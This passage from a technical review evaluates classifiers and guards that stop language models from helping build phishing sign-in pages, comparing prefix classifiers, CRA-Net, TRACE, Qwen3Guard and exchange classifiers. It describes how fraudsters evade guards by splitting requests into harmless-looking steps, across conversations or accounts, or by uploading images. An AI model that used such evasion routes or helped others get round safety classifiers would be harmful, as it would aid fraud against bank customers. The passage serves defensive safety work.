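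Saha Roy and colleagues argue that stopping a conversation late is good enough. They concede that a fraudster could ask for an unbranded sign-in page and add the logo by hand, but say the fraudster would still have to ask for the code that passes on the credentials, which their classifier would catch. This is convincing when the request contains something unusual, such as a private email address as the destination. Otherwise the request looks like one for an ordinary sign-in form, since they all send their data somewhere. If no brand has been mentioned, a guard that flags this step will also flag people building ordinary websites, but one that allows it will miss the unbranded phishing page.

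A live service also needs a rule for what happens after a flag. In the study's test data, once one prefix counted as phishing, every longer prefix in that conversation did too. This is reasonable when the flag is correct, since a customer who next asks about button colours is still building the same page. After a false alarm, however, a guard trained to follow this rule may keep blocking an honest developer until the conversation ends. A reviewer should therefore be able to clear the conversation, after which the guard should react only to what the customer adds.

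### Results on prefixes

The test set contained 597 phishing prefixes and 635 benign ones. The RoBERTa classifier trained on single prompts scored 0.96 for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, so it missed about 24 phishing prefixes and wrongly flagged about 25 benign ones.

These counts don't reveal how many customers the guard would have interrupted. The test drew on 82 legitimate conversations with an average of nearly eight prompts. If all 25 false alarms fell in these conversations, they might have affected only four, with almost every prefix flagged, or as many as 25, with one flag each. The guard would then have stopped somewhere between 5% and 30% of honest projects, and both ends of that range are compatible with an accuracy of 0.96. A builder should count interrupted conversations directly. (Precision on real traffic, where phishing is much rarer than in this balanced test, is a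 matter for the choice of threshold.)

The researchers also tested the classifier on prompts written by models that had not written any of its training data. They had Claude and Bard, then Google's chatbot, write phishing prompts for all eight page types and labelled a sample by hand.

| Prompts written by | Form | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | Single | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
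| Bard | Single | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Claude | Prefixes | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Bard | Prefixes | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Accuracy hardly fell, which is good evidence that the classifier had not merely learned the style of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers also tested it on public imitations of FraudGPT and WormGPT, two chatbots marketed to criminals. It flagged 233 of 240 conversations from the FraudGPT imitation and 219 of 240 from the WormGPT imitation. This test included no legitimate conversations, so it measures only recall.

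Accuracy fell to 0.80 on Claude's prefixes for one page type and on Bard's prefixes for another, which the averages don't show. Claude had listed the elements of the page separately, and the classifier did not recognise the request as phishing until the list was complete. Bard's prompts mentioned a logo without saying that it belonged at the top of the page, which led to errors because of the labelling rule about logos.

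### Two errors in the published figures

The table of results above gives "0.92 or 0.93" for whole conversations because the preprint by Saha Roy and colleagues reports both figures. Its text gives 0.93 for the classifier trained on single prompts and 0.92 for the one trained on whole conversations, but its table reverses the two scores. The published version has the same inconsistency. With 155 test conversations, the difference is only one or two cases, which is no reason to prefer either way of training.

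The second error, in the paper's breakdown of accuracy by page type, matters more to anyone who wants to know which kinds of page the guard misses. For the classifier trained on single prompts, the row for whole conversations is identical to the row for prefixes in all eight columns. This error is also in the published version. The row can't be right for whole conversations, because two of its entries are 0.98, which would take about 40 test cases each, and the test had only 73 phishing conversations across all eight types. The row's average is 0.96, the overall result for prefixes, so somebody most likely copied it from the prefix test by mistake. This classifier's accuracy on whole conversations of each type is therefore unknown. The classifier trained on whole conversations has a separate row, with an accuracy of 1.00 for six page types and 0.90 and 0.92 for the other two.

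### Whether the test contained harmless-looking steps

Neither error affects the headline result of 0.96, but the makeup of the test data does. Few of the phishing conversations in it seem to have consisted of steps that look harmless on their own.

The labellers had judged 1,255 prompts in the 258 phishing conversations to be phishing in themselves, an average of nearly five per conversation. The classifier had been trained to detect such prompts, and it needed to detect only one to flag a conversation. It didn't have to identify phishing from a combination of individually innocent requests.

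The suspicious prompts also came early. The 73 phishing conversations in the test supplied 597 phishing prefixes, about eight each. If these conversations had the average length of nine prompts, the label typically changed to phishing at around the second prompt. In the researchers' own attempts at building pages, however, three people with computer science training needed eight or nine prompts for the layout, then one to four more for the code that passes on the credentials. A guard for human users would probably have to process many more ordinary layout requests before a suspicious one appeared.

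A simpler guard might have done just as well on this test. It would check each prompt separately and, once it had flagged one, treat the rest of the conversation as phishing. Each conversation contains nearly five phishing prompts, and the classifier judges 94% of single prompts correctly, so this guard would seldom miss them all. The paper doesn't compare the prefix guard with this alternative, so the figure of 0.96 doesn't show that reading prompts together helps. For ordinary fake sign-in pages, accuracy rose from 0.90 on single prompts to 1.00 on prefixes, which is encouraging, but the whole improvement could be due to longer texts containing more prompts that are suspicious by themselves.

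The researchers trained the classifier on single prompts, so it never saw an example in which a brand in one request and a password field in another were suspicious only together. They also trained a classifier on conversation prefixes and report that it performed consistently across the different tests, but they give no figures. This result is unsurprising, because training on prefixes should help most with conversations in which each prompt is benign on its own, and the test data has too few of those to show the benefit.

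The researchers used LIME, which removes words from a text and records how the prediction changes, to check which phrases influenced the classifier. The influential phrases mostly matched the themes in the codebook, which is reassuring because the classifier might have relied on something irrelevant. The match also fits the simpler explanation that the classifier detects phrases in a prefix that the labellers had already marked as phishing.

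The guard's accuracy was 0.80 on Claude's list of separate page elements, lower than its average. This is the most relevant result because the list resembles a decomposed request more than any other part of the study does. The figure is imprecise because it comes from about 25 prefixes.

A better test would use phishing conversations in which labellers judge every prompt benign when read alone. Each should be paired with a conversation about a legitimate project, in which the user makes the same requests for as long as the two projects would plausibly overlap, like the matched controls that Sun and colleagues use. The prefix guard should outperform the simpler guard on these pairs to justify its extra computation. Pairs that stay identical to the end should be counted separately, since no guard can tell them apart.

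### Keeping the training and test data apart

The prefix test may also have been easier than it looks because some of its text may have been in the training set. The researchers split the single prompts into training and test sets, and separately split the conversations. Neither version of the paper states that they kept the prompts of the test conversations out of the training set. If both splits were random and independent, about 70% of the phishing prompts in a typical test conversation were also labeled training examples. The classifier could then have flagged many prefixes from memory. A builder can avoid this by splitting the data by conversation first, so that all the prompts from one conversation go into the same set.

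Even with a clean split, drawing the training and test prompts from the same source can inflate a classifier's score. Fomin (2026) measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He combined 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts, 105,000 in all, and trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it read them. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the classifier for one Llama model reached an AUC of 0.996. When he left out one collection at a time and tested on that, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the prompts contained many clues unrelated to harm.

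Fomin's classifiers looked for both harmful requests and attempts to manipulate a model, and they worked differently from RoBERTa, so the size of the drop may not carry over to phishing, though its cause probably does. In the collection by Mishra and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote the phishing prompts for web pages, emails and text messages, and Grok wrote the legitimate ones, so a classifier could score very well by learning to tell the two models apart. Saha Roy and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same two models for both classes, and their results with Claude and Bard are a modest version of the test that Fomin recommends. But machines still wrote all the sentences. Real customers make typing errors, change plans halfway and complain that a button has moved, and none of these studies can show how well a guard handles that. A service that already has users could find out by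 labelling a sample of their conversations, if its privacy terms allow it.

### Text that the classifier never reads

The 512-token limit causes a different kind of failure. The web prompts that Mishra and colleagues collected average 188 characters. At roughly four characters per token, about eleven such prompts fill the classifier's input. Conversations in the study by Saha Roy and colleagues averaged nine prompts, so most probably fit. Real web development conversations soon exceed the limit because customers paste in existing code and error messages, and a single page of code can be longer than 512 tokens.

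The effect of truncation depends on which part of the text the software discards. Many programs keep the beginning, so the classifier receives the same input for every later prefix, and its score stays fixed whatever the customer asks for. Keeping the end avoids this but may lose the first request, which named the bank. A builder could also divide the text into overlapping windows and score each one. This finds a telling passage anywhere in the conversation, but it misses a brand in the first window that matters only when combined with a destination in the last.

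When conversations outgrow the classifier's input limit, one remedy is a classifier with a larger limit, which takes longer to run on every prompt. Another is to keep a short running record of what the customer has asked for, listing the organisations named, the kinds of data the page collects and where it sends them. The guard reads this record together with the latest few prompts. This works only if the record includes everything that could later become dangerous, the condition *Reflections and Fragments* sets for a guard's memory. Either way, the test set needs conversations well over the input limit, with the organisation named near the start and the data's destination near the end.

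A text classifier also misses anything the customer supplies in another form. Saha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reproduce the design of a login page from an uploaded picture, without any prompts about the layout. They suggest combining their classifier with existing programs that recognise logos and login fields in images. The guard would then add the name of the organisation in the picture to the prefix as text, as if the customer had typed it. The prefix also leaves out the model's replies, and a guard that reads them can sometimes find evidence of phishing that isn't in the prompts or pictures.

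## Choosing a guard that reads the whole exchange

A guard that reads the model's replies as well as the prompts has new evidence after every turn. It might give a low score to a page layout, a higher one to a password field, and an even higher one to the code that sends the password away. The service has to use these scores to decide whether to continue or stop. It can act on the highest score so far, keep a running total in which older scores count for less, train a small network on the sequence, or have a language model read the transcript.

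Most of the evidence for choosing between these designs comes from studies of other harms. Saha Roy and colleagues tested their prefix classifier on phishing pages, but newer studies of conversation guards deal with weapons, general harmful requests, or manipulation by AI companions. In those cases, a harmful reply usually contains something that an honest user would rarely need. A phishing page can contain exactly the same code as an honest page, so the designs may transfer to phishing, but the accuracy figures probably won't.

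### The highest score and the fading total

Suppose a guard gives turn i a score s_i between 0 and 1. The highest score after t turns is:

M_t = max(s_1, s_2, …, s_t)

A fading total keeps a fixed share d of the previous total and adds the newest score:

R_t = d × R_(t−1) + s_t, starting from R_0 = 0

With d = 0.8, each earlier score loses a fifth of its remaining weight at every turn. Multiplying R_t by 1 − d gives the exponential moving average, a more common version that ranks conversations in the same order. The table applies both rules to one invented conversation.

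| Turn | Subject of the request | Score | Highest score | Fading total |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Layout in the style of a named bank | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | The bank's colours | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 3 | Password field | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Error message | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Where the form sends its data | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| 6 | Field for a one-time code | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.28 |

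A guard that acts when the highest score reaches 0.60 never stops this conversation, while one that acts when the fading total reaches 1.00 stops it at the fifth turn. The operator could lower the 0.60 threshold to 0.45, but the guard would then stop every honest project that contained a single request like the fifth.

The fading total, by contrast, can miss a single openly harmful request. If one scores 0.90 among harmless requests, the total may never reach 1.00, though the highest-score rule would catch it at once. The fading total can also flag an honest developer whose requests are all mildly suspicious. If each scores 0.25, the total reaches 1.04 at the eighth turn. Early evidence also fades, so by turn six the request that named the bank contributes only 0.10.

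Long conversations cause false alarms under the highest-score rule too, because each turn is another chance to cross the threshold. If each of an honest user's turns has an independent 1% chance of crossing it, the guard will stop about 18% of 20-turn conversations. A service can run both rules and act when either is triggered, but it will then have the false alarms of both.

Neither formula can detect a combination that the scores don't reflect, such as a brand in one request and a password field in another. Scoring the whole prefix at each turn avoids this problem. The loop that Saha Roy and colleagues used stops at the first score above the threshold, so it is a highest-score rule applied to prefixes.

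### CRA-Net, a network trained on the sequence

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), by a different team from GuardPhish, studies "conversational risk accumulation", in which every turn looks acceptable but the conversation as a whole is harmful. Its guard, CRA-Net, computes three signals after each turn.

- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting point. A small language model represents the opening request and a summary of the current state as lists of numbers, e_0 and e_t, and drift is 1 − cos(e_0, e_t).
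- **Accumulation** measures how much the replies have disclosed about each person, organisation or place. It is Σ w_k a_k² / Σ w_k^max, where w_k is the sensitivity of the facts disclosed about k, a_k is the share of k's listed attributes that the replies have revealed, and w_k^max is the highest possible w_k. Because of the square, a nearly complete profile counts for much more than a few scattered facts.
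- **Falling resistance** measures whether the model is refusing less often. It is the slope of the refusal rate over the last six turns, with the sign reversed.

CRA-Net adds five simpler inputs: the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of new names, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from an ordinary guard that judges one turn. A recurrent network updates a stored summary as each turn arrives and converts all eight inputs into a probability that the conversation is unsafe. The network can learn to give drift more weight when accumulation is also rising, which a fixed weighted sum can't do.

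The training conversations came from templates. The basic set has 1,200 conversations of eight user turns, half of them harmful and half harmless "twins" on the same topics. The harmful ones request a forbidden task in parts, gradually pressure the model, or gather sensitive facts. On held-out conversations from this set, CRA-Net had an AUC of 0.993. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the templates, and they retrained and retested CRA-Net. The AUC fell to 0.829 overall and to 0.417, worse than guessing, for tasks requested in parts. Much of the original score evidently depended on the templates' repetitive wording.

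A variant called CRA-Net DA did better, with an AUC of 0.919 on both versions, though only 0.735 for paraphrased tasks requested in parts. During training, the researchers penalised it whenever a second network could predict the type of harm from its stored summary, which pushed it towards features common to all types.

Leaving one type out of training altogether gave a worse result. When standard CRA-Net wasn't trained on tasks requested in parts, its AUC on them was 0.161 after training on two other types and 0.339 after training on four. Both scores are below 0.5, which means it usually ranked harmless conversations as riskier than harmful ones. A builder therefore can't expect a CRA-Net trained only on other types to recognise when a phishing page is being requested in parts.

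The signals would probably need replacing as well. When someone requests a phishing page in parts, the conversation stays on web development, so drift is low. The model has no reason to refuse a password field, so it shows no resistance that could later fall. The replies disclose nothing sensitive about the bank. Better inputs would record which organisation the page names, what data it collects and where it sends that data.

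### Results on human-written conversations

The researchers next tested whether a network trained only on the synthetic conversations could recognise harmful ones written by people. The harmful examples were 750 conversations from CoSafe, a collection of multi-turn attempts to get harmful answers from models. The harmless examples were 222 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had made public. The researchers also gave each full transcript to Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two language models already trained as guards, without training them further.

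| Method | AUC | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.997 | 100% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.929 | 15.3% |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 16.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.695 | 100% |
| Highest drift score | 0.616 | 64.4% |
| Fixed weighted sum of the three signals | 0.063 | 98.7% |

The two figures for Qwen3Guard contradict each other. If a guard can reach 90% recall only by flagging every harmless conversation, its AUC can't be above 0.95. The 100% false positive rate may come from how the test chose a threshold when many conversations had the same score. The AUC is more believable because it agrees with Qwen3Guard's results on the synthetic conversations, but a builder should measure the false positive rate again before relying on this guard.

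CRA-Net would also have been less useful than its AUC suggests. At the threshold the researchers chose on synthetic data, it caught only 20.7% of the harmful conversations while flagging 1.8% of the harmless ones. It ranked conversations fairly well, but an operator with only synthetic data would have set the threshold too high.

CRA-Net DA was very sensitive to the choice of threshold. In a version trained on five types of harm, a threshold of 0.476 flagged all 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT chats tested, and a threshold of 0.492 flagged none. The researchers found the higher value using those same chats, so another sample could easily produce many false alarms.

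The harmful and harmless conversations also came from different collections. Fomin found that classifiers can recognise which collection a prompt comes from, and this may explain some of the high scores here. It doesn't explain why Llama Guard 3 did so much worse than Qwen3Guard. On synthetic conversations, the two were almost equal, with AUCs of 0.996 and 0.992, so a builder using only synthetic tests would have had no reason to prefer Qwen3Guard.

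### When length gives away the answer

Every conversation in the human-written test had three user turns. The researchers matched the lengths because they had found that length was a confound in CoSafe, where it predicted the label but had nothing to do with harm. In the full collection, all 750 conversations labelled as gradual attempts had three user turns and all 1,050 in the comparison group had one, so a program that only counted turns would score a perfect AUC of 1.0.

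The fixed weighted sum of CRA-Net's three signals scored 0.9999 on this collection, but its AUC was 0.083 against ordinary ShareGPT chats that also had three turns. It had been measuring length and changes of topic, and ordinary chats change topic more than attempts to reach one harmful goal do. In an early check, the threshold chosen on CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary chats.

Another problem with the comparison group was that many of its single-turn conversations were direct harmful requests. The test treated these as negatives, so it penalised judges for flagging them. This must explain at least part of the low score of GPT-4o mini, which reached only 0.659 as a judge reading the full transcripts.

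Data on phishing pages could easily have the same fault. Someone who collects long phishing projects and short support questions about sign-in forms will get an excellent AUC from almost any guard that reads the conversation. Saha Roy and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their phishing and legitimate conversations had similar lengths. The simplest check is to report the AUC of a rule that only counts turns. If that AUC is far from 0.5, the builder should match the lengths of the two groups before drawing conclusions.

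### Language models that read the transcript

A language model used as a guard reads the actual words, so it can detect that a brand in the second turn and a destination in the sixth belong to the same page. Nobody has to choose signals in advance. On the first synthetic set, GPT-4o mini separated harmful from harmless conversations perfectly. Each conversation cost roughly $0.0003 and took one to three seconds to check.

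Mishra and colleagues recommend CRA-Net where such a delay is unacceptable, but its speed advantage is smaller than the network's running time suggests. The network takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, and computing the signals takes another 73 milliseconds per turn. At 128 turns, that rises to about 1.7 seconds per turn, because the program recalculates the signals over the whole conversation. Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read an eight-turn transcript. The paper gives about 1.2 seconds per conversation for Qwen3Guard, but its timing results don't include a measurement for that model.

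A high score on general harms is weak evidence of how well a guard will handle a category its makers didn't have in mind. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested larger versions of both guards on replies from AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. The harms included manipulation and control of the user. Qwen3Guard labelled 54.6% of the test conversations correctly and Llama Guard 3 48.9%, both lower than the 61.6% they would have scored by calling every conversation unsafe.

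Most guards cover fraud in some form, so phishing pages are closer to an ordinary guard's training than manipulation by a chatbot partner is. But Qwen3Guard let through nearly all the individual steps in DecompBench, and its makers may not have trained it to recognise a page that becomes fraudulent only when its parts are combined. Before using it, an operator should test it on complete phishing projects, paired with honest projects that use the same code.

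### TRACE, a model that checks before it answers

A provider can also train the answering model itself to examine the conversation before each reply. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRACE* with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their method changes how the model refuses, so only someone who can retrain the model can use it.

Before answering, the model writes a short structured record. It lists any signs of manipulation from a set of eleven, such as a claim of authority or a task that arrives in pieces. It then argues for an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent, rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10, and gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. The model answers normally at a score of 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5. Writing out both readings should prevent the model from refusing as soon as a sensitive word appears.

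The researchers trained the guard on 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. They cut each adversarial conversation into one example per user turn and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the record for every example. After ordinary fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They penalized the model twice as much for underrating the risk by one point as for overrating it by one.

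They compared TRACE with six other defences:

- Self-Reminder adds a safety reminder to the prompt.
- Llama Guard 3 acts as an outside guard, adapted to read several turns.
- X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard are models retrained on adversarial conversations.
- NBF is a filter that checks whether a conversation has left a learned "safe region".
- STAIR is a model trained to reason about the safety of single prompts.

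The next table gives average success over seven automated attack methods, each with 120 harmful goals, and the average share of harmless but sensitive prompts that the model answered fully.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| NBF | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Self-Reminder | 44.0% | 61.1% |
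| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE's most impressive result is its low rate of false refusals. It failed to fully answer about 7% of the harmless prompts, the same as the undefended model, while STAIR failed on nearly half. But the test used only single prompts. A developer who spends twenty turns on a bank's sign-in page gives the model many more chances to wrongly detect manipulation.

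TRACE's advantage over STAIR depends heavily on which attack methods the test used. Attacks using the five methods that also supplied TRACE's training data succeeded 12.5% of the time against TRACE and 35.2% against STAIR. For the two methods that were new to TRACE, the rates were 19.6% and 22.1%. The difference on the new methods is small enough to be chance, so TRACE may be no more robust than STAIR to unfamiliar methods, though it still refuses far fewer harmless prompts.

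The record adds an average of 251 tokens to each turn of an ordinary conversation and 521 during an attack. This is a small addition when the answer is a page of code. The method also cut average attack success on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

The harmful goals came from general collections, and in most of them the answer itself is objectionable. Miah and colleagues found that the model almost always answered at the first turn but refused 76% of the time by the seventh, as signs of manipulation built up. A person assembling a phishing page from ordinary requests doesn't need to pressure the model. TRACE might still detect that the task is arriving in pieces, but every web project arrives that way. The decision would then depend on how TRACE rates the two readings, with very little evidence to separate them.

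### Training pairs around the first unsafe turn

A guard has to judge a conversation before it ends, but labels usually describe the whole conversation. CRA-Net's training gives every turn the whole conversation's label and weights later turns more heavily. If a harmful project and an honest one begin identically, the same opening gets opposite labels, so the guard can do no better than give it an intermediate score, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

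Liao and colleagues avoid this by cutting each harmful conversation around the turn where the harm begins. A language model acts as judge and lists the replies that show the harmful behaviour. If t* is the earliest of these, the conversation provides two training examples:

- safe: everything up to and including reply t* − 1
- unsafe: everything up to and including reply t*

The researchers discard everything after the first unsafe reply. They take a safe example and an unsafe one from each conversation, unless the first reply is already unsafe, in which case they take only the unsafe example. The two examples differ by only one turn, so the guard has to learn what that turn changed, and the researchers can correctly label the harmless opening as safe.

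Such cuts matter because conversations often become unsafe partway through. When ten models played companions in seven-turn conversations, 83.6% of the conversations that became unsafe did so after the first reply, and 43.6% after the third.

The method produced 17,703 examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 of them and kept the other 857 for testing. On the test examples, accuracy rose from 46.7% for the original guard, given the same list of harms, to 73.5% for the fine-tuned one. The F1 score for detecting unsafe conversations rose from 26.4 to 77.5. The new score is only slightly above the 76.2 a guard would get by labeling every conversation unsafe, because 528 of the test examples were unsafe. The fine-tuned guard was much better at identifying the type of harm than at detecting whether there was any.

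For phishing pages, a builder has to define the turn at which harm begins, because each reply may be harmless on its own. A workable definition is the turn that completes a page that imitates a named organisation and collects its customers' credentials. In the bank example, the conversation would count as safe up to the password field and unsafe once a reply adds code that sends the data outside the bank. If the destination is unclear, labellers should apply the page-content rule they use for single prompts and leave the customer's identity to a separate check.

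All of Liao and colleagues' safe examples come from conversations that later turned harmful, so the training data contain no complete legitimate projects. Each safe example is also exactly one turn shorter than its harmful partner, which brings back a mild form of the length confound. Adding complete legitimate projects of the same lengths would address both problems.

### Exchange classifiers

Anthropic developed its classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first system, which had one classifier for prompts and another that read replies without the prompt. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, later testing found harmful replies that appeared harmless when classified on their own.

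An exchange classifier reads the reply together with the conversation before it. Suppose a reply is ten lines of code that send a form's contents to a web address. On their own, those lines could belong to almost any website. But if the model has already written a copy of a bank's sign-in page earlier in the conversation, they may be the last part of a phishing page.

The classifier first classifies the prompt in its context. As the model writes, the classifier scores the growing reply in small batches of tokens, and the service cuts the reply off if the score crosses the threshold. The customer can start reading before the full reply has been checked. But the service can't take back what it has already sent, and the early part of a phishing page may be enough to use. A service that builds whole pages could hold back the code until the check is complete, since few customers need to watch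 it appear line by line.

The two formulas for combining scores apply here to tokens instead of turns. The 2025 system trained its reply classifier on the highest score so far, because a single score above the threshold ends the reply. The newer system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token can't stop an innocent answer. Its training also puts most weight on the tokens where the classifier is most confident of harm, so the classifier can still score a harmless opening as harmless. In Anthropic's tests, this combination let fewer attacks through than training on the highest score.

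#### Cost and results against the earlier system

Reading every exchange with a capable model takes a lot of computation, so the final system works in two stages. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that reuses the answering model's internal calculations, checks all traffic with almost no extra computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decided the outcome. An operator who gets the answering model through another company's service usually can't see its internal calculations, but could use a small text classifier for the first stage.

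Anthropic paid outside testers to look for ways around four systems. A method counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost | Serious failures | Test attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
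| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system failed once in 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about four failures, so the difference could be luck. The three exchange designs together failed 8 times in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading the exchange helps. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the systems protected different versions of Claude, and Anthropic changed some questions and rewards during testing.

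No tester in the programme got the final system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme, after substantial effort, got the design with two text classifiers to answer all eight.

The final system uses 96.5% less computation than the rebuilt 2025 design. Sharma and colleagues reported that their original system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. If the rebuilt version added about as much, the final system would add less than 1%.

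*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 0.05% refusal rate for its final design, about a third lower than that of the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of production requests. The paper's headline comparison is with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which makes the reduction in false refusals look larger. The two intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

A guard for phishing pages would probably produce more false refusals than this, because few people ask Claude about anything close to weapons, whereas web developers routinely build sign-in forms. Even in Anthropic's tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so its errors fell more heavily on honest users whose work was close to the forbidden subject. With a phishing guard, those users would include developers working for banks and shops.

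Faulty software around a good classifier can also let harmful text through. During the 2025 tests, an error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the reply classifier had flagged the content. A builder should check both the classifier's output and the text that reaches the customer's screen.

### Choosing a design for phishing pages

A two-stage exchange classifier is the best starting point for a service that can train one. A small classifier can read every prefix of a conversation and pass suspicious conversations to a language model that reads the replies too. Pairs of conversations cut just before and just after the turn that completes the phishing page, together with complete honest projects, would give both stages suitable training data. A service that can't train a guard could begin with Qwen3Guard in the second stage if it does well on the service's own phishing tests.

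No study has compared these designs on phishing pages, so this choice is based on how they work. It would be worth comparing them before a service pays for the more complex ones. A fading total over prefix scores takes almost no effort to add, so CRA-Net would be worth using only if it performed better on the same conversations.

All the designs in the table miss a task that a customer splits across separate conversations, and none can tell a bank's developer from a fraudster when their exchanges are identical.

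| Design | What it reads | Cost | What else it misses | Harms in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | One score per turn or prefix | Almost nothing beyond the scoring | Many mild signs, none above the threshold | General harms, using drift scores only |
| Fading total | The same scores, with older ones counting less | Almost nothing beyond the scoring | A single strong sign; early evidence that has faded | General harms, using drift scores only |
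| CRA-Net | Eight numbers per turn from prompts and replies | 73 ms per turn at eight turns, rising with length | Types of harm absent from its training; anything its signals don't measure | General harms |
| Qwen3Guard | The full transcript | About 1.2 s per conversation, by the paper's estimate | Harms outside its makers' categories | General harms; AI companions |
| TRACE | The conversation before each reply | Retraining the model, plus 251 to 521 tokens per turn | Ordinary requests made without pressure; possibly new attack methods | General harms |
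| Exchange classifier in two stages | The conversation and the reply as the model writes it | 3.5% of the rebuilt 2025 system's cost; needs the model's internal calculations | Conversations that the first stage doesn't pass on | Weapons |

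## Linking requests across conversations and accounts

A customer can ask for a bank-style layout on Monday, a password field on Tuesday and the code that sends the form's data on Wednesday, each in a new conversation. A conversation guard starts each one with an empty prefix, so it never checks the bank's name and the password field together. The models tested on DecompBench also had no access to earlier steps, because the researchers cleared the history after each one.

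When a customer splits the work across conversations, the model no longer has the earlier code. To get help fitting the parts together, the customer has to paste them into one conversation, where a guard can read them all. Only customers who can join the parts themselves avoid this.

### What a provider has to keep

To connect separate conversations, a provider needs to keep a record after each one ends. Each entry needs the sender's identifier, the time, and either the text of the request or a summary of it. For phishing pages, the summary could list the organisations named, the kinds of data collected and where the data goes. This is the same running record that helps with very long conversations, but it covers the whole account.

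Choosing an identifier for linking requests is difficult. Sun and colleagues distinguish a "linkable group", the requests that a service can connect, from an "access coalition", a party that can pool all the answers it receives. The two may not match, since a design agency may share one account among ten developers, and one person may hold several accounts. A guard that groups requests by account can therefore combine unrelated innocent projects or fail to connect the parts of a harmful one.

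Many people also reach a model through another company's product, so the model's provider may see only that company's account. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that these companies send a safety identifier for each user, so that it can block one person instead of the whole organisation. Microsoft likewise relies on user information sent by its customers to detect potentially abusive users. A company that sends no such information has to guard against abuse by individual users itself.

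### How well a guard detects separate steps

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025, previously titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested guards on single steps and then on users. They built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a set of 50 biology and 15 cybersecurity multiple-choice questions. A stateful defence keeps information from earlier requests.

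GPT-4.1 wrote the questions as more harmful versions of those in WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. They kept about 1% of the candidates. Someone with only a weak model would therefore need a stronger model's help with these questions, and a well-guarded model would rarely give it if asked directly.

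To test detection, the researchers had a small model split questions into parts. They labeled parts of the new questions harmful and parts of the original WMDP questions, which Claude almost never refused, harmless. The table gives Llama Guard 3's AUC on these parts and, for comparison, on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into answering a whole forbidden question.

| Guard | Divided requests | Jailbreaks |
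|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The original guard did little better than guessing on divided requests. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the prompts helped considerably, but it still did much worse than on jailbreaks.

Even 0.76 may be too high an estimate for phishing pages. The same model produced the steps used to train the fine-tuned guard and the steps used to test it. GPT-4.1 also rewrote all the harmful questions and none of the harmless ones, so the guard could have learned to recognize its style, the kind of clue that Fomin found in other collections. The harmless questions did deal with hazardous subjects, which made the test harder than one against everyday chat. But a guard against phishing would have to distinguish malicious requests for sign-in forms from legitimate ones.

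### The window and the buffer

Brown and colleagues next tried to detect harmful users. Each simulated user had a history of 10 to 400 requests. Harmless users sent only harmless requests, while each request from a harmful user had a set chance of being a step in a harmful task. Such a guard is meant to flag the user before the task is complete, but the test measured only whether it labelled the user correctly.

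Their simpler design is a rolling window. The service keeps the account's latest requests, fewer than 100 because of the classifier's input limit, and the classifier evaluates them together. Each new request replaces the oldest one regardless of content, so a request that named the bank disappears once enough others have followed it.

The other design is a buffer of the account's most suspicious requests, which works as follows:

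1. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scores each new request by itself.
2. The service keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests in the account's history, however old they are.
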